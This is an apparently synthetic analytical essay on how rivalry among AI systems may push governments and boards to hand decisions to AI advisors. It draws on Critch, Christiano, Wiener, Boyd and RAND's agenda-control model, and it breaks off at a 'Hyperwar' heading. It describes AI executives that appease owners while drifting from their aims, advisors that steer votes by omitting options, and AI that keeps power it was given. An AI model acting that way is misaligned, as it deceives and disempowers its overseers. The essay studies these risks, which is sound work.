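# Relying on AI advisors to keep pace with AI rivalry: the delegation trap

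## The argument that fast rivalry forces people to delegate

The delegation trap is an argument about people living among competing AI systems, or among governments and companies that use them. Such competition may sometimes give people an opening. For example, when two rivals fall out, a third party can for a while bargain with one of them or act while both are busy. According to the argument, people can use these openings only by handing the analysis, and eventually the choice, to their own AI systems, and so they lose the independent judgment that made the openings worth having.

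A world is multipolar when several AI systems, or several powers using them, compete and none dominates. A decision window is the time between learning of an opening or threat and when acting on it no longer helps. An AI advisor supplies assessments, options or recommendations, while a person keeps the formal authority to decide. An AI agent carries out the task itself with little human involvement. The line between advisor and agent is not sharp. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisors, cites evidence that AI suggestions can change what people write and the opinions they express, even when they keep final approval.

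### Why several rivals might be safer than one

If a single dominant AI system turns out to have the wrong goals, nobody will be strong enough to correct it. In a draft on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new superintelligent system has a ten percent chance of sharing human values. With one system, the chance of a good outcome is ten percent. With a large population, about a tenth of the systems will side with humanity, and people may also find a place in coalitions with some of the others, as small states do in international politics. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge a world with many systems safer, though they warn that people could become casualties if the systems fight each other for long. This reasoning depends on each system's values being independent of the others', but developers who copy one another's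 training methods might produce systems that all go wrong in the same way.

Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, adds that having several powerful systems gives developers a chance to learn. If the first turns out badly, they can do better with the second and third, and the well-behaved systems can contain a rogue one, provided that attack is not much easier than defence. Millidge also gives the opposing argument that competition may push even well-behaved systems to drop whatever slows them down, including helping people. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay on the same question, lists the danger of war as a drawback of the single-system world, since a credible bid for total dominance could provoke rivals into striking first. If two evenly matched systems were in conflict, people might also be able to decide which one wins, even if they were too weak to beat either.

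The most exact version comes from an economist. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, assumes an AI system that cares nothing for people, that no government can punish, and that wants something people produce. In each period it can steal everything, which is worth S to it, or skim a smaller amount, T. If it steals, people move their production to a rival's territory for good, and it earns only s from then on. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, measure how much the system values the next period relative to this one. Skimming pays at least as well as stealing when

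δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

that is, when the discounted loss from people's flight is at least as large as the immediate gain from taking everything. With invented values of S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, the condition is δ ≥ 0.5, so a moderately patient system holds back.

In Thompson's model, people see the theft and leave before the next period begins. If they instead need k periods to notice and leave, and the system collects S in each period, the left side shrinks to δᵏ(S − s). With the same invented values and δ = 0.9, the threat of leaving still works after a delay of six periods (0.9⁶ is about 0.53) but fails after seven (about 0.48). This extension is not in Thompson's paper, but it shows how much his result depends on people reacting quickly. Thompson notes that the protection also disappears if the rival systems collude.

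Speed affects whether a multipolar world comes about. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model, the first system to develop defeats the second whenever the first's attack time is shorter than the second's lag plus the second's defence time. For someone who expects a lag of months, and attacks and defences that take days, they calculate a probability of at least 92 percent that one system ends up alone. A defender who waits for human approval takes longer to defend, so wanting to keep the world multipolar is a reason to delegate.

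### Five premises

Written out in steps, the trap runs as follows.

1. The openings that rivalry creates are short.
2. People without AI are too slow to assess an opening and act on it in time.
3. AI advisors are fast enough.
4. Advice that nobody can check before the window closes is in effect a decision.
5. Repeated use makes the dependence lasting.

If all five hold, people who use the openings give up their own judgment, and people who keep their judgment miss the openings.

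The claim that openings will be short rests mostly on thought experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the events of the past century squeezed into ten years. In this scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. They quote Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, as saying that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". This is good evidence that haste makes crises worse, but weak evidence that a split between AI rivals would be brief, since alliances can stay broken for years. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, finds it unclear how often opportunities are so brief that human decision-making is the real limit, even in cyber operations, where one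 would expect speed to matter most. Cyber campaigns have several stages, and one slow stage keeps the whole campaign slow.

The claim that people are slow to adapt is easier to defend. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that faster technology does not speed up human thought, learning or conversation, and that many institutions run on fixed schedules. They compare the effect to a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

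Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect those who refuse AI guidance to fall behind those who accept it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives the examples of a chief executive whose competitors have AI aides and a commander whose adversary has AI-assisted command. Both hand over control because refusing would put them too far behind. Lohn thinks an organisation may delegate simply out of fear that its adversary will, whatever the machines can really do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the same pressure in armed forces, where a race rewards speed until human oversight becomes impractical. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) describes a dilemma in which people who refuse AI help lose agency, the power to reach their ends against competitors who use it, while those who rely on it lose autonomy,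 the power to choose those ends.

However, a government with a fast advisor can still be slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advisors to help considerably, but they still see human brains and institutional schedules as the bottleneck. Lohn doubts that even handing strategic decisions entirely to superhuman machines would remove the delay, because somebody must still find out what the people with a stake in the outcome want. A leader whose advisor answers in seconds and whose cabinet takes days may be tempted to stop consulting the cabinet, which would turn the advisor into something close to an agent.

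Research on oversight supports the claim that unchecked advice amounts to a decision. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a "zone of indifference" in which people accept decisions without further scrutiny, and warns that overseers who get too many requests for approval start to approve them without proper checks. They then keep little more than nominal authority. Psychologists call a related fault automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Automation bias is a failure of attention, which training or better design might reduce, but the trap can catch even an alert and sceptical official who has no time to check the advice. A second AI system is not an easy remedy, since human review may come to depend on yet more AI, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe of AI-run administration in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

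Lasting dependence is the most disputed step. Hendrycks and colleagues call it "self-reinforcing" because people lose the skills they no longer practise, and small handovers that each look sensible add up to one that nobody chose. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* records the objection that people have long owned software that far outperforms them at many tasks, and this has not generally disempowered them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also denies that dependence must end in disempowerment, because people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who holds authority. Both objections are strong when users see results quickly and can switch. A driver who follows a navigation program finds out the same day whether it works, but a government that makes an offer to one of two hostile powers may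 wait years to learn whether the advice was good, and will never see what the alternative would have led to.

The individual premises are thus better documented than the argument as a whole. The literature on AI rivalry mentions that people might play AI systems against each other, but *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) takes the idea no further, treating the interaction as too complex to formalise easily. The argument also needs all five premises to hold in the same case. If each held in four cases out of five, independently of the rest, all five would hold together in about one case out of three.

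### Wiener's version of 1960

The worry about speed is much older than today's AI systems. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the common belief that a machine must stay subject to its makers because it can produce only what they put into it. He granted that people might eventually understand any machine, but argued that they might do so too late, so that human criticism of a fast machine "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". This can happen even if the machine is no more intelligent than its owner, as long as it is faster.

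Wiener explained the mechanism in terms of feedback. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and still fall over, because he gets no feedback about his body's position. Similarly, an owner may have a working off switch but lack the information he needs to know when to use it. The owner of an automatic bottle factory, set to maximise production, may go bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also expected learning machines to take part in "push-button war". Since nobody could train them on real wars, their programmers would have to use war games, and a machine might then win on points while sacrificing national survival.

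Most of these examples concern machines that act, but Wiener's passage about slavery applies to AI advisors. A slaveholder wants a slave to be intelligent enough to be useful and also obedient, and Wiener thought that nobody could fully have both. He supposed that many clever Greek philosophers enslaved to less intelligent Romans must in practice have directed their masters. The Roman would have given the orders and owned the results, but based his orders on the Greek's thinking.

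Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In a passage that Today in Science History reproduces, he wrote that a machine has no will and that the intentions it seems to show are its programmer's. Samuel may have been right about will, but that does not answer Wiener's argument about time, since the bottle factory has no will either. A better criticism is that Wiener argued by analogy and did not explain why an owner could not run the machine more slowly. Rivalry is one reason, because an owner who slows down loses to one who does not. In an interview for U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener blamed the danger on "intellectual laziness", which suggests he thought effort could prevent it. But effort cannot prevent people from delegating when the deadline is too short for them to make the decision themselves.

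### The twelve-hour case

In an invented example, a government's AI advisor reports that two rival powers, until now partners, have split. It recommends secretly making one of them an offer that will be worthless after twelve hours. The recommendation rests on 40 factual claims about matters such as troop movements, messages and money. The government has six teams of analysts, and each team needs 1.5 hours to check one claim against sources the advisor did not supply. To show the effect of time, the table compares the twelve-hour window with two shorter ones.

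| Decision window | Claims one team can check | Claims all six teams check | Claims taken on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| 3 hours | 2 | 12 | 28 |
| 1 hour | 0 | 0 | 40 |

With twelve hours, the teams can check all 40 claims in ten and a half hours and spend the remaining ninety minutes on discussion. With three hours, they can check only 12. If exactly one of the 40 claims is false and the teams choose which to check at random, they have a 70 percent chance of missing it. With one hour, no team can complete a check.

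More staff would help in the three-hour version. Twenty teams could check everything, though they would have no time left to discuss the findings. In the one-hour version, no number of teams is enough, because a single check takes more than an hour. The government would need quicker checks, work done in advance, or a later deadline.

In all three versions, the head of government receives the same recommendation, has the same legal authority to reject it, and signs the same order. With twelve hours, the leader signs after judging the evidence, but one hour leaves time to judge only the advisor. That may still be a reasonable basis for signing if the advisor has a long record on similar questions.

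Real claims, unlike those in the example, differ in importance. If the case for the offer depends on three of them, six teams could settle those in ninety minutes. But someone has to identify the three, and if the AI advisor does that, the check is no longer independent.

### What a decision-maker can keep or lose

Formal authority is the same in all three versions, so a test of real authority has to check four other things. A decision-maker can lose any one of them while keeping the rest.

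- Information: knowledge of the situation from some source other than the AI advisor.
- Options: the ability to find and weigh courses of action that the advisor did not propose.
- Refusal: the ability to say no at a bearable cost.
- Reversal: the ability to undo or change the decision once its effects begin to show.

In the one-hour version, the head of government cannot independently check the information and probably has no options beyond the advisor's list. The leader can still refuse, but would lose the opening. How easily the government can reverse its decision depends on what it offered, since a private message is easier to withdraw than a public guarantee of defence.

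Research on control supports splitting the question up. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Achieving them requires a repeated loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, similar to the OODA loop in military doctrine (observe, orient, decide, act). Any stage can fail, and an intervention can fail simply because it comes at the wrong time. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of AI agents in everyday life and work, also judged separately how much work an AI should do, how closely people should stay involved, how much the AI should lead, and who should make the consequential decisions. But their preferences are a poor guide to what a cabinet could insist on during a crisis, when a rival sets the pace.

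Chin and colleagues also note that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A delivery company can get its parcels delivered without steering its trucks. By the same reasoning, a government could let an AI advisor decide the timing and wording of the secret offer and still control its foreign policy, as long as ministers had chosen the aim beforehand and could change course afterwards.

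## Whether a board that automates its chief executive gives up control

A company's board already controls the company indirectly. The directors appoint a chief executive, set broad aims, and meet from time to time to hear what the executive has done. The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that the board could lose control if an AI system replaced the executive, even if the system were loyal and the board seemed to give up nothing. The replies to his essay include some of the best arguments for delegation.

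### Boards that stop checking in

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) imagines software that first recommends business decisions to managers and then makes the decisions itself. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another faster than regulators or the companies' own directors can follow, until the boards cannot tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Eventually the companies use up resources that people need but machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water, and people die out.

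Critch tells the story several times with different details. Software replaces managers before engineers in one version and after them in another. In one version the companies bypass the banks, while in another some banks automate themselves to keep up. Because the ending stays the same, he calls the process robust and agent-agnostic, meaning it survives interference with any one participant and does not depend on who plays which part. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant, where anyone may lead and a person who wanders off soon rejoins. If he is right, making one company's AI safer changes little as long as all the companies remain under pressure to produce faster.

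Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what their users intend), asked why a loyal executive would not sit down with the board and explain the danger. Critch answered with a more detailed story, in which the automated executive at first meets the directors regularly and they correct its course. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to act without them more and more often. Even if the executive warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but neither the boards nor their executives manage to strike a deal.

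The table gives invented payoffs to one board when it and a single rival each choose whether to keep their check-ins.

| | Rival keeps check-ins | Rival drops check-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Board keeps check-ins | 10 | 3 |
| Board drops check-ins | 12 | 6 |

The board earns more by dropping its check-ins whether the rival keeps its own (12 rather than 10) or drops them (6 rather than 3). The rival faces the same choice, so both drop their check-ins and earn 6, when both could have earned 10 by keeping them. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise without any deception by the machine or mistake by the directors, who can foresee the outcome.

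Critch's essay also includes two versions of a war story that bear on whether a human approver makes a difference. In both, two countries build systems to detect each other's attacks. In the first version, the systems retaliate automatically. In the second, people watch the output, under public orders to retaliate with everything if the system reports an attack. A false alarm leads to the same catastrophe in both, because although people make the final decision in the second version, their government has already told them what to decide.

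### What a loyal executive would do

Christiano replied that the executive in the story is not loyal. He regards it as a textbook case of misalignment when a system keeps its owner content from day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants, or holds on to its owner's property unless the owner checks on it every day. Critch prefers to treat alignment as a matter of degree. In his view, an executive can be aligned well enough for the board to keep it running, and it becomes slightly less aligned with every cancelled meeting.

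Another participant suggested that the two men disagreed about how hard a check-in is. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, the executive starts out only slightly off course. If it takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, the owner never had much control. Deadlines matter as much as difficulty. The analysts can check every claim in the twelve-hour case, but none with a one-hour deadline. The advisor is equally loyal in both cases, so a government can end up in the position of Critch's board without any fault in the machine.

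Christiano also thought that the pressure to abandon human values was weak. He estimated that if the average owner reinvested 99 percent of income, an owner who reinvested 95 percent and spent the rest on living well would lose about half of their share of the world while the economy grew ten-thousandfold. On a simple model in which wealth grows in proportion to the reinvested part of its returns, the loss is only about 31 percent, which helps his case. An owner could apparently keep spending on human purposes for a very long time. But the calculation describes steady growth, in which a slightly slower owner falls only slightly behind. It doesn't cover deadlines, such as when a government has twelve hours to act and loses the whole opportunity by taking thirteen.

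Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, at first thought the stories described disloyal machines. Critch asked her to point to a single decision that showed disloyalty, and offered to explain how a loyal machine could have made it. He agreed with her that loyal systems might still harm each other's owners, as herders harm each other when each puts too many animals on a common pasture. Kosoy's stronger objection was that people with loyal AI systems can ask those systems to design ways to cooperate. The systems would also have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they saw even a small chance that the others would do the same.

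This reply is better than Christiano's, because the boards in the story already know about the danger and lack only a deal. Critch's account of the check-ins suggests an answer, though he did not put it to her in these terms. A good draft agreement is useless until the boards sign it and keep to it, and antitrust law, which Critch mentions, restricts what competitors may agree to.

Whether such a deal would last depends partly on how quickly cheating comes to light. Suppose the two boards in the table face the same choice again and again, and each promises to keep its check-ins until it catches the other dropping them. Let δ be the weight that a board gives to the next period, as in Thompson's model, and let the rival need k periods to notice. A cheat earns 12 for k periods and 6 from then on, instead of a steady 10. The deal holds when

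δᵏ ≥ 1/3

With δ = 0.9, it survives a delay of ten periods (0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35) but not eleven (about 0.31). Ten periods is ample time if a board can see what its rival is doing. But a company's approval procedures are much harder to observe than its prices, and a foreign cabinet may leave no trace of whether it really examined its advice before acting.

Google DeepMind's *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026) gives another reason to doubt Kosoy's proposal. Most AI research trains agents as if the world were a fixed source of feedback, although releasing an agent changes how everyone else behaves. The paper argues that a superintelligence trained this way will probably cooperate badly. This argument is about training methods, and it doesn't rule out a system that cooperates badly itself but can still draft a sound treaty when its owner asks.

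Carl Shulman, another participant in the discussion, thought governments were better placed than boards. A few great powers hold most of the relevant industry. They already regulate companies for much less serious reasons than preventing human extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Loyal advisors would tell their leaders what unrestrained competition was likely to bring, and only a handful of leaders would have to agree. Critch was less hopeful. His personal estimates, made without a model, were a 10 percent or higher chance that two or more cultures will race each other into human extinction this century, and a chance of about 3 percent at most that a single system will take over.

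One participant then described how loyal AI advisors might start a war. In this scenario, the advisors are good at many things but bad at bargaining, and they persuade their leaders, in good faith, to make rigid threats. The leaders believe them because they have been right about other subjects. Shulman doubted that anyone would delegate so much to systems that could not foresee the result. The scenario is still a fair warning about relying on track records, because governments can test an advisor on routine forecasts far more often than on a crisis between nuclear powers.

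### Letting AI compete while people deliberate

Christiano's wider case for delegation starts by separating deliberation, in which people think, learn, and settle disagreements about what they want, from competition, in which they earn money, run campaigns, or fight wars. Competition pushes people to delegate to whichever AI is available first, whereas deliberation would lead them to delegate only when they trusted an AI's judgment more than their own. Rivals could protect deliberation by agreeing to pause their competition, but they would have to pause economic development as well as fighting, because growth also gives an advantage later.

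Christiano's alternative is to separate competition from deliberation. Each person has a loyal AI system earn, defend and if necessary fight on their behalf while they deliberate at an ordinary human pace. Once people know what they want, they tell their systems how to use what they have gained. This is the most direct answer to the delegation trap, which arises only if handing over fast decisions also means handing over judgment. If Christiano is right, people can postpone the judgments that matter most, because in the meantime the AI only has to gather influence they can use for whatever they later decide.

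In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano explains why people who postpone choosing their goals need not lose to a rival that already knows what it wants. Suppose an AI system with its own goals holds 1 percent of the world's resources and people hold the other 99 percent. Following an argument by Jessica Taylor, he divides the people into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If every group acquires influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry all 100 parties should expect equal shares, and people keep 99 percent. The assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use to gain long-run influence, people have a matching strategy that leaves them free to choose their goals later.

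People also want things other than long-run influence, which increases the AI's expected share. If the AI invests all its resources in influence and people invest only a tenth of theirs, the contest is 1 against 9.9, and the AI can expect about 9 percent of the future instead of 1 percent. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss rather than a slide towards having nothing. One obvious way the assumption could fail is that people's own AI systems might not be aligned, in which case the hostile AI could apply a quality of thinking that people could not copy. Christiano discusses about ten other ways it could fail.

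The argument works best for flexible resources. Someone who has money, computing power or spare factories can decide next year how to use them. A secret offer to one of two hostile powers is much less flexible, since it creates a partner with expectations and perhaps an enemy with a grievance. If ministers conclude after a year of deliberation that they should have stayed neutral, their AI advisor cannot restore their neutrality. Many of the opportunities that rivalry creates are similarly hard to reverse, so decoupling protects a government that wants to build up strength much better than one that wants to exploit a quarrel.

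### Persuasion and bargains that lapse

Christiano admits that persuasion does not fit neatly on either side of his division. People cannot deliberate well without hearing from others, but anyone they hear from may filter the facts or play on their fears. A rival who expects to win arguments by becoming cleverer sooner also has a reason to race ahead, which pressures everyone else's deliberation. He suggests that people deliberate separately for a time, or agree early to avoid certain kinds of manipulation. He doubts there is a clean solution, and does not think aligned AI would provide one.

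Governments would find separation especially difficult. In the twelve-hour case, the ministers learn about the split from the same AI advisor that proposes to exploit it. If they later take time to consider their aims, most of what they know about how the first offer turned out will also come from that advisor. Even an honest advisor could mislead them with a summary that leaves out consequences nobody asked about.

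Fair bargains may be available only for a limited time. Two rivals who do not know which of them will win have good reason to promise each other decent treatment. Suppose they compete for 100 units of resources with even odds, and each side's satisfaction is the square root of what it gets. Gambling on the whole amount is worth 5 on average (half of √100), while an equal split is worth about 7.1 (√50), so both prefer to share. Once one side has won, it can get a satisfaction of 10 by keeping everything, so it no longer has this reason to share. If the AI systems compete at full speed while the people negotiate at a comfortable pace, the winner may be obvious before the people have agreed on anything.

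Christiano has proposals for this as well, which he calls "pretty weird". The rivals might quickly promise not to look at the result until they had reached a proper agreement, though a government could hardly avoid learning who had won a war or an economic race. Or they might promise to divide the winnings according to a careful prediction of what they would have agreed before knowing the result. In a simpler version from ordinary diplomacy, states sign agreements about a technology before they know who will lead in it, though the leader may still break the agreement later.

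He also worries that decoupling would protect bad thinking. At present, communities that reason badly tend to lose influence to those that reason well, which gives people some incentive to correct their mistakes. If loyal machines preserved everyone's position however badly people reasoned, leaders with false beliefs could keep both their power and their beliefs.

### Influence that came from being needed

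So far the directors have kept at least their legal powers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a conference version of their work on gradual disempowerment, that such powers have only ever been part of human influence. People influence economies, cultures and states partly by explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need them. A state that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and officials must keep them reasonably content. If AI does the work, the state loses much of that reason to look after its citizens, even if elections continue. Changes in one area can then weaken people's influence in the others, for instance when economic power shapes political decisions.

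In a company with human managers, an order that would ruin the shareholders or poison a river has to pass through people who can object, resign or tell a newspaper. The directors may never have thought of these people as part of their control over the company. When the board automates management, it removes these people, and the directors have to find out about every later mistake in some other way.

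Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, disputes how far this goes. He accepts that ordinary citizens could lose influence as their labour loses its value. But he finds the story convincing only when it involves misaligned AI or when a few people, such as capital owners and heads of government, keep power while others lose it. A few dozen people would control the leading states and AI companies. If their AI systems were truthful, these people would know what was coming, and Davidson expects them to cooperate because they would face the same choice repeatedly and could punish cheats. He guesses that a world in which alignment succeeds and all humans still lose power is about a tenth as likely as catastrophe from misaligned AI or extreme concentration of power.

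Davidson also objects to treating every handover as a loss. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might give them more effective control over their situation than they have now, so refusing to delegate could be a grave mistake. For example, a government that wants peace would be better served by a skilled AI negotiator that faithfully pursues its aims than by a clumsy minister.

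In reply, Kulveit questioned the idea that a few dozen people control great institutions. He thought the person nominally in charge often serves the institution. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but the King now has little say in setting or spending them. Another commenter pointed out that English kings lost their power through open conflict, not by imperceptible steps. Charles I was beheaded after a rebellion, and James II was driven from his throne after defying Parliament.

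History supports the commenter, but Kulveit's question about whom a government's AI serves is still unanswered. If the AI is loyal to the state as a whole, he expects officials to end up approving whatever it decides. If it is loyal to the president personally, the republic has moved a long way towards dictatorship. Critch's board faces a similar choice, because an executive devoted to the company's growth and one devoted to its directors will eventually recommend different things.

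After setting out his criticism, Davidson tried to build the strongest case against it and found that case more convincing than he had expected. In this scenario, about twenty companies and several blocs of countries compete. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so developers stop offering systems that tell unwelcome truths. Countries also cannot verify that a rival's AI will keep a promise. One country's AI would have to inspect the rival's data and code, and the rival refuses because it cannot verify the inspecting AI. Davidson still considered this outcome unlikely, partly because employees and officials have strong reasons to want truthful systems for themselves.

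If Davidson is right, the head of government in the twelve-hour case is among the people least likely to lose control, at least if the advisor is aligned. Parliament and the public are in a weaker position. They may have relied on officials and diplomats working slowly enough for them to learn what the government was doing while they could still stop it.

### Counting votes and choosing options

Kulveit and his critics argue about influence without measuring it. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to measure it in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the American research organisation RAND. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A decisive coalition is a set of participants who can settle a choice if they agree, whatever the others want. A minimal coalition is a decisive coalition that would no longer be decisive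 if it lost any member. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten minimal coalitions.

Moon and Boudreaux track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They describe three ways AI can reduce human agency. An organisation can remove people from the decision (human disenfranchisement), give AI systems decision-making power (AI enfranchisement), or let AI systems shape which alternatives reach the people who decide (agenda control). The table applies these measures to an invented committee.

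| Committee, deciding by majority | Votes needed | Minimal coalitions | Minimal coalitions of people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Three people, after two lose their seats | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Five people and two AI systems with votes | 4 | 35 | 5 |
| Five people, with an AI system choosing the options | 3 | 10 | 10 |

Giving two AI systems a vote has a large effect. People still hold five of the seven seats, but 30 of the 35 minimal coalitions now include at least one AI system. These numbers stay the same if an AI system chooses the options the board votes on.

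Yet agenda control can largely determine what a committee decides. Suppose, as an extreme case, that there are six possible responses to the split between the two rival powers, and all five committee members would rank them in the same order if they saw the full list. If the AI advisor presents only the two they would rank fifth and sixth, all five will vote for their fifth choice. The minutes will record a free and unanimous decision, although the members never saw the four options they would have preferred.

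Disagreement among the members does not protect them. If nobody abstains or is indifferent, one option in every pair wins a majority. An advisor that knows the members' preferences can secure any option that beats at least one other, by pairing the two. At most one option can lose to all the rest, so the advisor can secure at least five of the six, whatever the members prefer.

The advisor can do damage without a hidden aim. If it picked two of the six options at random, the committee's best option would have a one in three chance of reaching the vote. A list of four would raise that chance to two in three. A longer list therefore offers some protection, but the members need time to read it, and a short decision window may not leave enough.

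Analysts can capture agenda control in the coalition counts by applying them to the whole process, not just the vote. No group of members can bring about an option the advisor has left out, so any coalition that is decisive across all six options must include the advisor. However, it is hard to know that there were six options. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms because people would not know about the options the AI had excluded.

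AI can also weaken organisers' control of the agenda. Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, point out that language models can combine opinions that people express in their own words, so participants need not choose from a preset list. The committee could use this by having each member write down a preferred response before the advisor drafts anything. Some of the organisers' power over the agenda would then pass to the system that combined the answers, which is why Blair and Larson look for ways to guarantee that the combined statement is fair.

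Moon and Boudreaux also define an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. This condition alone is not enough to tell who has lost power. A five-person committee that requires unanimity meets it, since its only decisive coalition is the whole committee. But if the single coalition consists of one AI system, people have no say left. The membership of the coalition matters as much as the number of coalitions, so a monitor who tracked only the number could raise a false alarm or miss a real loss of control.

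### What has to hold for delegation to preserve control

Delegation can preserve control, but only under conditions that the board in Critch's story does not fully meet. The AI system must be aligned with the people who delegate to it, and those people must be identified more precisely than as "the company" or "the state". It must also warn them truthfully when its work is leading to an outcome they would not want. Even with a perfectly loyal system, the board would still face the prisoner's dilemma, so the system must also be good at reaching agreements that rivals can verify.

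The people in charge need to be able to redirect the system in practice. A legal right to dismiss the executive gives them little control if nobody else can run the company. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons why a loss of control might become permanent. AI systems that held power might not return it, people might no longer have the skills to take it back, and removing the systems from every institution that used them would be costly and complicated. Moon and Boudreaux therefore advise organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and to maintain the expertise, institutional knowledge and deliberative bodies needed to do so. For high-stakes fields, including military applications, they suggest a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions.

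This advice deals more with whether a board can reverse course than with what it would lose by doing so. Critch's directors could reinstate their check-ins at any meeting, but they would fall behind if their rivals didn't do the same. They could realistically use this power only if they had a large enough lead to give some of it up, or an agreement that made their rivals slow down too.

People also need protection from persuasion, including the unintended kind that comes from always hearing the machine's view first. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide. A falling override rate could mean that the advice has improved or that people have stopped examining it. When Boudreaux uses AI, he sets out his own ideas before asking the model anything, because he expects to accept whatever it offers. A cabinet with only an hour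 to decide could do the same, since writing down a few options takes minutes. That would help the ministers notice a missing option, but not judge whether the advisor's claims about the rival powers were true.

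## Military doctrine that treats faster decisions as an advantage

In Critch's scenario, company boards cancel their meetings because slow companies lose business. Armed forces had a theory about the advantage of quick decisions long before AI could help make them. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot, developed the theory, which is best known as the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). Boyd did not think speed alone won wars, but later writers simplified his loop and used it to argue for removing people from decision-making.

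### Boyd's loop

*A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018), the published edition of briefings that Boyd kept revising into the 1990s, starts from air combat. A pilot who manoeuvres faster than his opponent can react keeps changing the situation before the opponent's response takes effect. Boyd concluded that armies as well as pilots should operate at a faster tempo than their adversaries or, better, get inside the adversary's four-step decision loop.

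- Observe: take in information about the surroundings, the opponent and the effects of one's own earlier actions.
- Orient: make sense of that information with the help of culture, inherited traits, past experience and fresh analysis.
- Decide: choose a course of action, which Boyd treated as a hypothesis.
- Act: test the hypothesis, which produces new things to observe.

Suppose one side completes Boyd's decision loop in ten minutes and the other in thirty. By the time the slower side acts, the faster side may have changed the situation three times. Boyd expected repeated mismatches like this to cause confusion and eventually collapse. A side can create them by shortening its own loop or lengthening the adversary's, so deception and surprise serve the same purpose as speed.

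Boyd called orientation the most important part of the loop because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. Someone with a false picture of the opponent can go through the loop quickly and make the same mistake each time. Boyd thought people needed competing, independent channels of information to cope with anything unfamiliar. He quoted the historian Martin van Creveld's account of Yeshayahu Gavish, an Israeli general in the June 1967 war. Gavish listened to his subordinates' radio networks himself and had staff officers follow two of his divisions and report to him directly. He once corrected an "entirely false" impression of the battle that was forming at a brigadier's headquarters. A head of government who knows only what an AI advisor reports has no independent channel for checking it.

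Boyd also favoured delegation. He wanted commanders to state their intent and let subordinates work out how to achieve it without losing time waiting for permission. But he thought this worked only if leaders and subordinates had enough experience in common to see a situation in similar ways. He warned that without this harmony, varied and rapid action leads to chaos.

Much of this was lost as the loop became popular. Polk found in *A Critique of the Boyd Theory* that most of the American services used the four steps just to describe how command works, and that only the Marine Corps accepted the fuller theory. Even there, General Charles Krulak, quoted in *Colonel John Boyd’s Thoughts on Disruption*, summed up what the Marines had learned from Boyd as "compressing time". The familiar diagram of four arrows in a circle is not Boyd's. His final sketch has feedback between the steps and lets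 orientation guide action directly, without a separate decision.

The obvious way to speed up the simplified loop is to shorten its longest step. Once sensors and software have sped up observation, that step is usually a person thinking. Boyd's editor, Grant Hammond, points out that Boyd's idea of rapidity included knowing when to slow down. Boyd also described the goal of the contest as surviving on one's own terms and improving one's "capacity for independent action". An army that speeds up by handing over its judgment may complete the loop faster than its opponent but lose some of that capacity.

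### Hyperwar

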